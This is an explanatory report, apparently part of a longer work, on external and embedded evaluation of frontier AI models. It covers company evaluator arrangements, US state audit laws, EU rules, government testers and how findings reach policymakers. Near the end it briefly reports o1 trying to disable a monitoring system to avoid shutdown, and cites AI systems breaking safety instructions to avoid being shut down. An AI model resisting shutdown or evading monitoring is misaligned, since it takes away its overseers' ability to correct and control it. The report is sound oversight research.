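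Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because Apollo's main argument for embedding evaluators was that dangers may arise in such models before release. If Transluce discovered that an internal model routinely deceives its users, it could tell the committee, which could act on the finding, but it couldn't include the finding in the report. The public would again be relying on OpenAI's own governance.

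### How the arrangements compare with the five conditions

The table sets the published terms against the conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter.

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers. Accenture and Anthropic are both investing in the work. | Transluce takes no payment and controls its report, but OpenAI approves its embedded staff. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers. |
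| Differing views | METR, SecureBio and Accenture, with others in discussion. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold. | Four assessors with mostly separate tasks. |
| Transparency | No veto. Anthropic decides what falls within the categories for redaction. | OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models but can go directly to the safety committee. |
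| Protection from retaliation | Anthropic can't block an unwelcome finding. Funding is unsettled. | OpenAI can't have Apollo redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce can appeal to executives and the safety committee. |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. | Varies by task. Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. |

Anthropic comes close to meeting the letter's condition on access, and OpenAI clearly falls short. The two companies differ less on transparency. Both can keep evidence out of a report, but OpenAI's assessors have secured useful rights to explain what is missing.

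Protection from retaliation is the weakest point of the arrangement. Transluce's published terms don't include a promise that OpenAI won't sue over an unflattering report, and they don't secure Transluce's access afterwards. The two organizations plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will probably finish its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the second. OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce and so can't threaten to withhold a fee, but needing that agreement puts Transluce under the same pressure that METR described in its earlier pilot.

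Anthropic acknowledged in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody had settled how to fund them.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's programme. He considers the assessors good choices and notes that nobody forced the company to do this. But he argues that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge of 12 September. OpenAI presents it as fulfilling the company's commitments under the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible, and does not mention the pledge. He takes this omission as a sign that OpenAI may be retreating from the stronger promise, and hopes the pilot will be a step towards it.

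Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages show what employees tell one another when no evaluator is present. For example, a company might claim in its safety case that staff investigate every alert, while its Slack messages could show that they began ignoring one noisy alarm in August.

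OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations had no standards yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships and share what it learned. Ahmad said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

That describes the access fairly but doesn't answer the criticism. OpenAI could have good reasons to start small, especially with four organisations at once and no established way of doing it. But Altman had promised employee-like access, and one of the company's assessors says it hasn't been given that.

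The programme still gives outside evaluators much more time and access than they had before. In January, Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days with a model. Transluce's six weeks include 30 weekdays, counting Christmas and New Year, and Apollo's four months include more than 80. Assessors can also now examine training data, checkpoints and monitoring records that outsiders seldom saw before.

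### Talking to staff

The rules about contact with employees may prove as important as access to the models. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx objects that employees are the ones who can tell evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not yet approved, and can ask the company for statements about things they have learned informally.

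Some control over conversations between engineers and evaluators is reasonable, because an engineer might casually reveal a trade secret unrelated to safety, and the evaluator might work at a competitor's offices the following month. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. But the engineer with the most worrying information may be the one who least wants the company to know about the conversation, and asking OpenAI for permission would reveal who wanted to talk.

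OpenAI has also dismissed three researchers over information they allegedly shared with METR. A company has to be able to enforce confidentiality, but dismissals like these may make employees more cautious even with approved evaluators, particularly if they aren't sure what they are allowed to say. The open letter's fourth condition would not help them, because it protects evaluators from retaliation but does not mention the employees who talk to them. A clear written rule on what employees can tell an embedded evaluator, with protection for anyone who follows it, would be better for both the company and its employees.

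### Coming to see things as the company does

Evaluators who spend months in a company's offices may start to share its assumptions. They eat lunch with the people whose work they are judging, learn the company's vocabulary, and hear its explanations for strange results. The risk is greater when the evidence is ambiguous, as METR often found at Anthropic.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a company's monitoring has a serious gap, which is odds of 1 to 4. The evaluator then finds five odd records, each twice as likely to appear if there is a gap as if there isn't. If the records are independent, each one doubles the odds, so all five raise the odds to 32 to 4, or a probability of about 89 per cent. A single record raises the probability only to 33 per cent. If a friendly engineer offers an innocent explanation for each record and the evaluator goes back to 20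 per cent each time, the evaluator's estimate will never exceed 33 per cent, however many records turn up.

The engineer may be right every time, and without the engineer's explanations evaluators would raise many false alarms. Keeping a list of the odd records and weighing them together at the end would guard against this error. A second opinion from a colleague who has never met the engineer would also help, though confidentiality rules may make that difficult. Short stays also reduce the danger, but they leave less time to learn how the company works.

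Nobody has measured how strong this effect is among AI evaluators. METR's first embedded assessment is mildly reassuring because METR disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold, but it did so after only a few weeks, and the pressure probably grows with time.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. But a bank can't send its examiners away, because they work for a public authority with legal powers, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic planned to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. An evaluator with public funding and a legal right to be there would no longer need to please the company to keep its position, though it could still become too sympathetic to the company.

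## When a finding can stop or change a product

An evaluator working on site at a company can find a serious fault and still have no say over whether the product stays on sale. Suppose the evaluator finds that the company's medical chatbot often tells women with nausea and jaw pain, who may be having a heart attack, to take an antacid. Whether the company changes the chatbot depends on who else learns about the fault and what they have the power to do.

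### From a private fix to a recall

The weakest consequence of a finding is that the assessor privately tells the maker, who decides whether to repair the chatbot. This can be quick, and it keeps details of the flaw away from anyone who might exploit them. But if the maker decides the repair isn't worth the cost, patients never find out about the flaw.

Publishing a finding adds outside pressure on the maker. The assessor decides whether to publish if its contract gives it that right. Otherwise, the maker decides. All three companies that Gender Shades named released new versions within seven months, although nobody had ordered them to. A company with no close competitors would probably feel less pressure.

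A maker can also lose contracts or insurance over a known fault, and the customer or insurer makes that decision. A hospital's contract can let it suspend the chatbot if an assessor reports a dangerous fault, but someone using the chatbot at home has no such contract. An insurer can raise the premium or refuse cover until the maker fixes the fault. Governments can also set conditions when they buy AI. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) notes that California recently began requiring AI vendors that want state contracts to address risks such as bias and harmful content.

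If a chatbot injures someone, a court can order its maker to pay. An assessor's report may greatly help the injured person's case, because it can show that the maker knew about the danger. Suppose a repair would cost $2 million, the fault injures 20 people a year, and each successful claim costs the maker $500,000. If one injured person in 20 wins, the maker expects to pay $500,000 a year and may be tempted to leave the fault alone. If the report raises that share to one in four, the expected cost rises to $2.5 million a year, which is more than the repair. The maker therefore also has a reason not to commission a report, or to have its lawyers commission one in the hope of keeping it confidential.

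The strongest consequence of a finding is a regulator's order, which can take the chatbot off the market even if the maker objects. The regulator makes that decision using evidence from the assessor. Orders and lawsuits usually take much longer than a private fix, however, so a patient may be better protected if the maker acts on the finding voluntarily.

### What California's two laws do

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, neither of which requires a company to hire an auditor.

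SB 813 creates an official status for AI auditors called the independent verification organisation (IVO). The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the state's Government Operations Agency has designated for its demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. The agency must write the application rules and criteria by 1 January 2028. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider at least whether they can assess risks, have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and are independent of the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for example over a misleading audit report or a lapse in cybersecurity.

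An IVO can take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The law also lets companies choose their own IVO, so it keeps the main weakness of Gujarat's old audit system, in which plants chose and paid their auditors. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the Legislature. The report must cover its methods, funding and governance but need not include its findings about any company's AI.

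AB 1405 covers anyone who performs a "covered AI audit". Both laws define this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. If a state law required the chatbot's maker to keep records of complaints, an audit of that record-keeping would count. A test of how often the chatbot misses heart attacks might not count, unless some law required the maker to control that risk. Much of METR's and Apollo Research's testing of frontier models would probably fall outside the definition.

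The statute in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Auditors must list the laws they audit against, their certifications, the standards they apply and the basis for any claims that their methods are accurate. The law does not require them to pass an exam. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct on the agency's website, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry or refer the case to the Attorney General.

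AB 1405's rules on independence are stricter in places than AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard. An auditor can't assess its own work, and nobody working on an audit can negotiate for a job with the company during it. In a covered audit, that would rule out the kind of job talks that Bak-Coleman noticed in METR's disclosures. Auditors also can't assign anyone who had an important role in the audited work at the company within the previous 12 months. Earlier versions of the bill also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit, but the signed law would let them accept a job the day after the audit ends. Licensed accountants satisfy the independence rules by following those of their own profession.

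The auditor gives its report to the company. It must describe each deficiency, suggest remedies where appropriate and disclose any important gaps in the evidence or access. That last duty is valuable because if a company withholds its logs, the auditor must at least record that. However, AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state, so a bad finding may lead only to a private fix.

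Under SB 813, companies need not hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit to develop, deploy or operate AI in California, and failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself make them liable. But if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", so a jury could hear that the medical chatbot had passed its audit and still find its maker liable.

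California's SB 1119, which Governor Newsom has signed, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have independent child-safety audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). A child who suffers actual harm from a violation, or a parent acting for the child, can sue.

### Why California started with the auditors

*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, gives his reasons for writing SB 813. He thought California had to act because Washington was unable or unwilling to, and he wanted to carry out a recommendation of the expert panel whose report also informed SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI.

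The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) made the case for regulating auditors before requiring audits. Early versions of several bills, including SB 53, had required outside audits, but none of those requirements had become law by July. Business groups had objected that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", with no comprehensive standards and no robust rules for auditors' conduct. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who could audit and how. If the state builds that framework first, the objection will be much weaker the next time someone proposes mandatory audits. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the laws were only a first step towards requiring audits.

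OpenAI also supported both bills. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) explains that the company would prefer Congress to require technical assessments, because federal rules could set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. Lehane thinks California can help work out those rules until Congress acts. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the bills it now supported, and said the recent jump in AI capabilities had made it reconsider. Supporting a voluntary scheme is a small commitment for a company of that size. Fathom, which helps fund the audit think tank AVERI, sponsored SB 813 and has more at stake.

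The Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, opposed both bills. In *BSA Calls for Workable, Risk-Based AI Rules in California* (2026), it complained that the bills "put the cart before the horse". In a letter to McNerney eleven days later, the Business Software Alliance (2026) argued that legislators should first decide which uses of AI need an outside check, and only then regulate the people who perform it. It also worried that a state title would make weak auditors look credible, since SB 813 sets no minimum experience and requires no accreditation. It preferred that companies assess the impact of their own high-risk systems and that auditors follow international standards.

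The Alliance's most specific objection concerns lawsuits. SB 813 gives weight to audits that follow an "identified" standard but doesn't specify who identifies the standard or how. Companies might therefore feel they had to buy audits to protect themselves in court, which would make a voluntary scheme compulsory in practice. The Alliance asked for a clause stating that the lack of an audit can't by itself prove negligence, but the signed law doesn't contain one.

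The complaint about standards is correct. The bill once included a commission to write them, but on 24 August legislators removed the commission, which the Alliance welcomed, and left the reference to standards in place. The complaint about pressure seems weaker, because a voluntary law can hardly change what careless companies do unless it gives them a reason to take part. The Alliance's argument about the right order is also somewhat weaker now that SB 1119 has created an audit requirement, because somebody has to decide who is fit to do those audits.

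### Other states that have prepared for audits

Illinois is the only state so far to require audits of frontier developers. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, compares Illinois with California and Virginia. Connecticut has planned a pilot scheme.

| State | What the law does | Must companies take part? | What a bad finding can lead to |
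|---|---|---|---|
| California | Sets up IVOs and a registry of auditors | No, except for child-safety audits of companion chatbots | A private fix, or evidence in a lawsuit |
| Illinois | Requires yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | Yes | A published report and fines |
| Connecticut | Runs a pilot with up to five IVOs from July 2027 to June 2030 | No | Loss of verification and of its value in court |
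| Virginia | Orders a study of how to license IVOs | No | Nothing yet |

The Illinois law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law and describes any deviations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The company has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report and to send the report to the Attorney General and the state's emergency agency. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes.

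This arrangement is much stronger than California's, but a clean audit wouldn't mean that a model was safe. The law mainly requires each company to write a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, so a company could pass by following a weak framework. The fines are also small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, so the fine for not having an audit could be about the same as the cost of the audit. Large companies will probably worry more about being embarrassed by a published report.

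Connecticut's pilot instead rewards companies for being verified. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) analysed the bill in April, before it became law. Under that version, a verified company sued for injury or property damage could use its verification as evidence if the verifier had checked for that kind of harm. It would lose this right if it had been reckless, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required. A company that wants the protection therefore has a strong reason to act on a verifier's findings. The verification would not help the company in a case brought by the state. Sources disagree about which bill contains the pilot. BABL AI, an audit company, says it is in SB 5, which was signed on 14 May, while Fathom says it is in HB 5222.

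WilmerHale counts Virginia among the states with an auditing framework, but the Transparency Coalition describes only an order to study licensing and recommend legislation.

None of these state schemes explicitly empowers an auditor or regulator to stop a frontier model's release over a bad finding. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should block or reverse the release of any that failed technical tests. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed IVO twice a year, and a federal centre could refer problems to the Attorney General, but the bill would not create the power Amodei proposed.

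### Where the EU requires an outside check

The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, before a company can sell a high-risk AI system. For most high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, the company does this check itself. An outside body must do it for certain biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, unless the company has fully applied the EU's recognised technical standards. Where EU product-safety law already requires an outside assessment, that assessment must also cover the product's AI.

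EU law on medical devices requires an outside body to certify most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so a medical chatbot would probably need a certificate. The maker chooses and pays this body, which creates a conflict of interest. But the body can refuse or withdraw the certificate, and the maker can't legally sell the device without it. Few other AI assessors have such direct power over a product. A general chatbot that people happen to ask about chest pain can fall outside the requirement, which depends on the maker's intended use for the product.

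The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the rules for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that safety law already covers from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Frontier models need no outside certificate, and the company decides whether a model's risk is acceptable even when outside evaluators find a problem. The Code of Practice asks its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose "systemic risk", and to give those evaluators "appropriate" access. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. A company can go without outside evaluators if the model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed, or if it looked for evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone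 qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models through its AI Office, although companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The AI Office can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it, and require access to the model through the company's interface or to its source code. The Commission can then request that the company reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. A company that ignores the request can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

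Experts appointed by the AI Office don't have to stay on good terms with the company to keep their access. But these powers mainly concern models already on the market, so they are better suited to removing a dangerous model than to preventing its release.

### What government testers can and cannot do

The UK's AISI and the US CAISI have much weaker formal powers. They can test models under agreements with developers, draw on classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, warn the developer and advise their governments. Neither can compel a developer to hand over a model, delay a release or change a product. If AISI found that a model could help someone attack a power station, it would have to persuade the company to act, or ask a minister to try.

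In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a separate American process. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a classified set of benchmarks for the ability to carry out advanced cyberattacks. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary. Thirty days is about 21 weekdays, so the longest review would just meet the minimum of 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues proposed, but it would cover only cyber risks.

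The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres have secure facilities, and restrictions on their outside work keep them from depending on developers' money. Using them would probably improve the technical work, but government agencies would still make the final decisions and the public would still see little of the evidence.

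Even where testing is voluntary, the American government can use other powers to stop a product. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Export controls don't require the government to obtain or publish an assessor's findings before it acts.

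### The dispute over AISI's access

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later *Politico*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told *Politico* that this was the government's policy for every new frontier model, and that "they're American companies". Neither company had confirmed the request by 25 September, when Kelly (2026) relayed the report in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

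AISI has usually tested models before their public release. Kelly said it was the second time that month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

If the report is accurate, AISI lost its chance to find faults before the public was exposed to them. It could still test the released products as an ordinary customer, but only with the companies' safeguards on. AISI's earlier test of Claude Mythos 5 ran without the safeguards of a general release, so a customer could not have repeated it.

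The companies and their users lost a second opinion. Suppose the American and British testers each have a 60 per cent chance of noticing a fault, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will miss it 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4), but the American testers alone will miss it 40 per cent of the time. The real benefit of a second team is probably smaller, because the two use some of the same methods.

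The American government may have had a sound reason to go first, since a model with new hacking abilities could affect its own security. But the companies could have delayed release until AISI had reviewed the models too.

AISI had no enforceable right of access, and it could have lost its access while still on good terms with both companies. Voluntary access depends on both the developer's goodwill and the government with the most influence over the developer. Britain could require access by law to any frontier model sold there, but the companies might then face contradictory demands from two governments or delay releasing their models in Britain. An easier improvement would be for developers to list, with each new model, the bodies that tested it before release and those that asked to but could not.

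## How findings reach policymakers

Government institutes such as AISI can brief ministers directly, but most outside assessors have no official standing with legislators. Their findings usually go through intermediaries, who decide which ones to pass on and how to describe them. The table compares the main routes and roughly how long each takes.

| Route | Who selects the evidence | Time | How a finding gets lost |
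|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific synthesis | The expert authors | About a year | It falls outside the scope, or becomes one line among hundreds |
| Commissioned expert report | Experts picked by whoever wants the report | Nine months in California | Legislators adopt only the easier recommendations |
| Testimony | The committee that invites the witnesses | Days or weeks | Another witness contradicts it, or the hearing is about something else |
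| Public consultation | Officials, from whatever people send in | Months | Officials summarise it away, or a new government drops the policy |
| Standards committee | Committee members, often from industry | Usually years | Members settle for vague wording that they can all accept |
| Staff lent to government | The lender and the agency | As long as the posting lasts | The person leaves |

Researchers often use several routes at once to reach policymakers. For example, *Policy and Regulation*, from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, lists safety researchers' contributions to parliamentary reviews, government white papers and workshops for regulators. The list shows that they took part, but not whether any rule changed as a result.

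### Speaking to officials directly

Testimony is quick, but the committee chooses both the witnesses and the subject. Toner (2026) gave *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* at an April hearing on China's theft of American innovation, where a witness would have had little chance to raise findings about medical chatbots. Toner, who leads a research centre at Georgetown University, told the senators about having served on OpenAI's board. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) addressed a House subcommittee about AI and cybersecurity in June. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' own industry body.

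Evaluators also approach governments directly. *Our work advancing scientific understanding to foster an effective international evaluation ecosystem* describes Apollo Research's visit to meet American officials. Apollo also sent written evidence to a consultation by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. No intermediary could weaken Apollo's views before they reached the government. But the consultation was held to help carry out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later rescinded. Apollo also had its usual commercial interest in evaluations.

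Someone has to summarise the submissions to a large consultation. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting in July 2026, received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand from people and organisations (United Nations, 2026). That was too many to read aloud at the meeting, since two eight-hour days would have allowed about 38 seconds for each.

Laws often leave technical details to standards committees. Reich gives the example of a law requiring digital watermarks on AI content, which nobody could enforce until experts had agreed on what counts as a watermark. Committee members can therefore decide much of what a law means in practice, long after legislators have voted. The International Network's guide to automated testing could inform such standards, though it has no legal force.

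Lending staff to government lets an expert advise officials while they are still drafting. Stanford paid Reich's salary at the US AI Safety Institute from April 2024 to January 2025, under a law that lets outside organisations pay for people who become full-time government employees. This suited an institute with so little money, but it lost Reich's expertise when the arrangement ended. Reich cited uncertainty about the institute's future as one reason for leaving. A foundation with strong views on AI could also use such an arrangement to fill an agency with people who share those views.

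### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for a shared account of what scientists know about advanced AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, is the second edition of that account. The UK government commissioned it, and its secretariat is run by AISI and Mila, a Canadian research institute. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and leads its writing team of more than 30 people.

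Governments nominate members of the advisory panel but not the authors. The panel has nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The 29 countries include China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

Outside specialists review the early drafts. The government nominees, senior researchers, civil-society groups and companies then comment on a full draft. The companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so developers can object to what the report says about their own models. The writers decide which comments to accept, and the nominees give "technical feedback only". By contrast, governments approve the summary of each major UN scientific report on climate change line by line. This makes it hard for them to disown the conclusions later but also lets them soften the wording.

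The report makes no specific policy recommendations, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about policy to accept the same evidence. It also leaves others to say what the evidence implies. IISD, a sustainable development think tank, wrote that the report "recommends layering multiple approaches" to managing risk. This describes the technical discussion fairly, but a hurried reader could take it as support for a particular law.

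The report's scope excludes some findings. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, while the 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. An audit like Gender Shades would probably now be out of scope.

Others go out of date. Planning for the 2026 edition began a year before publication. If the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, the range the UN's scientific panel cites, it grows over twelve months by a factor of between

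2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 and 2^(12/4) = 8

so a measurement from the start of the process could badly understate what models could do by the end. The writers update their drafts, so the real gap is smaller, but it starts growing again on the day of publication.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes a list of members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and none can work for the UN. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must continue to disclose them. The panel can't consider military AI.

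Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the UN's science panel on AI. The General Assembly had adopted the panel's terms without a vote. It approved the members by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen it. Ukraine abstained because one panel member is Russian.

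The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue, and governments can question its co-chairs in the General Assembly up to twice a year. The resolution gives governments no right to edit the report. It requires the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can't recommend policies.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after its members' terms began, and plans a full one for 2027. The report presents the members' "broad consensus", but they do not have to endorse every point. They found that methods for evaluating AI are underdeveloped, that institutions for independent assessment are "embryonic", and that most countries, including many rich ones, can't assess frontier models themselves. These countries depend heavily on syntheses like this one because they have no evaluators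 of their own.

### From California's working group to SB 53

In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as a stricter version of what later became SB 53. The same month, he asked three scholars for a report on how to govern AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group released a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments and published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September.

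The report sets out principles and takes no position on any bill, so matching it to the law requires some judgement. The right-hand columns below follow the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*.

| What the working group favoured | What SB 53 does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public information on safety, security and testing | Large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summaries of their risk assessments with each new model | Mostly adopted |
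| Public information on how developers get training data and how people use the models | Nothing on the data, and only the intended uses of each model | Mostly left out |
| Third-party assessment of risk | Large developers describe how they use third parties, and how far outside evaluators were involved | Weakened |
| A safe harbour for outside researchers | Nothing | Left out |
| Whistleblower protection, perhaps for contractors too, and for reports of dangers that break no law | Covers serious dangers that break no law, but only for employees who handle the risk of critical incidents | Partly adopted |
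| Compulsory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, with a narrow definition at first | Developers report critical incidents within 15 days, and the public can report them too | Mostly adopted |
| Thresholds that can change, and that don't rely on company size or on training compute alone | More than 10²⁶ computing operations, plus revenue above $500 million for the main duties, with a yearly review | Mixed |

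The biggest loss between the report and SB 53 is third-party assessment. Bommasani and colleagues call it essential, but a developer can apparently satisfy the law by stating that no outside evaluator was involved. The report's sixth principle lists whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as key ways to increase transparency. Legislators copied that sentence almost word for word into the law's opening findings but removed "third-party evaluations". SB 813 and AB 1405 revived the idea in 2026.

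Legislators followed the advice to start with a narrow definition of an incident and adopted a very narrow one. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and only if the model did something such as help make a weapon or escape its developer's control. For example, a medical chatbot that sent home a thousand people with heart attacks, in separate cases, would not meet this definition.

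On thresholds, the working group had warned that a small company can build an influential and risky model, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. SB 53 still exempts developers with low revenue from its main duties, but the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year. The review must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law applies, how easily it can work that out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Bommasani and colleagues list the same three considerations as "determination time", "measurability" and "external verifiability". The match is strong evidence that legislators used the report when drafting the law's working provisions as well as its preamble.

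The report didn't necessarily cause the law. The bill was introduced on 7 January 2025, ten weeks before the draft report, and passed the Senate on 28 May, before the final report (FastDemocracy, *Artificial intelligence models*). The California Legislature's analysis of the bill, also titled *Artificial intelligence models*, lists three advocacy groups as its sponsors. It also shows that the Assembly added the duty to publish safety frameworks in amendments dated 5 September, so the report may have had some influence. But leading developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, and the sponsors had good reason to write a milder bill anyway after the governor vetoed an earlier one. The report probably helped most by making a second veto less likely, since the governor had chosen its authors.

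Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Illinois has since used the same two thresholds, computing power and revenue, in its audit law, so both states have set aside the same part of the experts' advice.

### What makes a finding usable

Legislators can act more easily on a finding that refers to a threshold set in advance. Suppose a regulator has said that a medical chatbot may miss at most 1 heart attack in 100. An evaluator tests it on 300 heart attack cases and finds 9 misses, a rate of 3 per cent with a plausible range of about 1.5 to 5.6 per cent. The evaluator can write that the chatbot misses about 3 heart attacks in 100, and very probably more than the 1 allowed. This wording expresses the uncertainty without statistical terms, and a legislator can repeat it accurately.

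Methods also need to be comparable. Bommasani and colleagues describe what three companies reported in early 2025. OpenAI rated its risk levels "Medium" for weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy. Anthropic said its next model might well need "ASL-3" safeguards, and Google said Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning" threshold for cyberattacks. Each company used its own scale, so a legislator with all three statements couldn't tell which model was the most dangerous.

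People often leave out the conditions of a test when they pass on its result. In one experiment, OpenAI's o1 tried to switch off a monitoring system 5 per cent of the time, after testers had led it to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down for pursuing its goal. The UN panel's summary says that AI systems have broken safety instructions in laboratories to avoid being shut down, but doesn't say how often or in what circumstances. A minister who reads only the summary can't tell whether this behaviour is rare or routine.

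A report's timing can matter as much as its quality. The final California report came out 87 days before the Assembly passed SB 53. An equally good report published in October would have been too late to affect that law.

### Acting now or waiting for better evidence

Bengio and colleagues call the central difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The California and UN reports use the same phrase.

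Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence includes more than harm that has already happened. For example, people can know that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without seeing one explode. They also cite the Stern Review, a British study which estimated that unchecked climate change could cost at least 5 per cent of economic output a year, compared with about 1 per cent for cutting emissions. Tobacco and oil companies knew about the harm their products did and hid it from the public.

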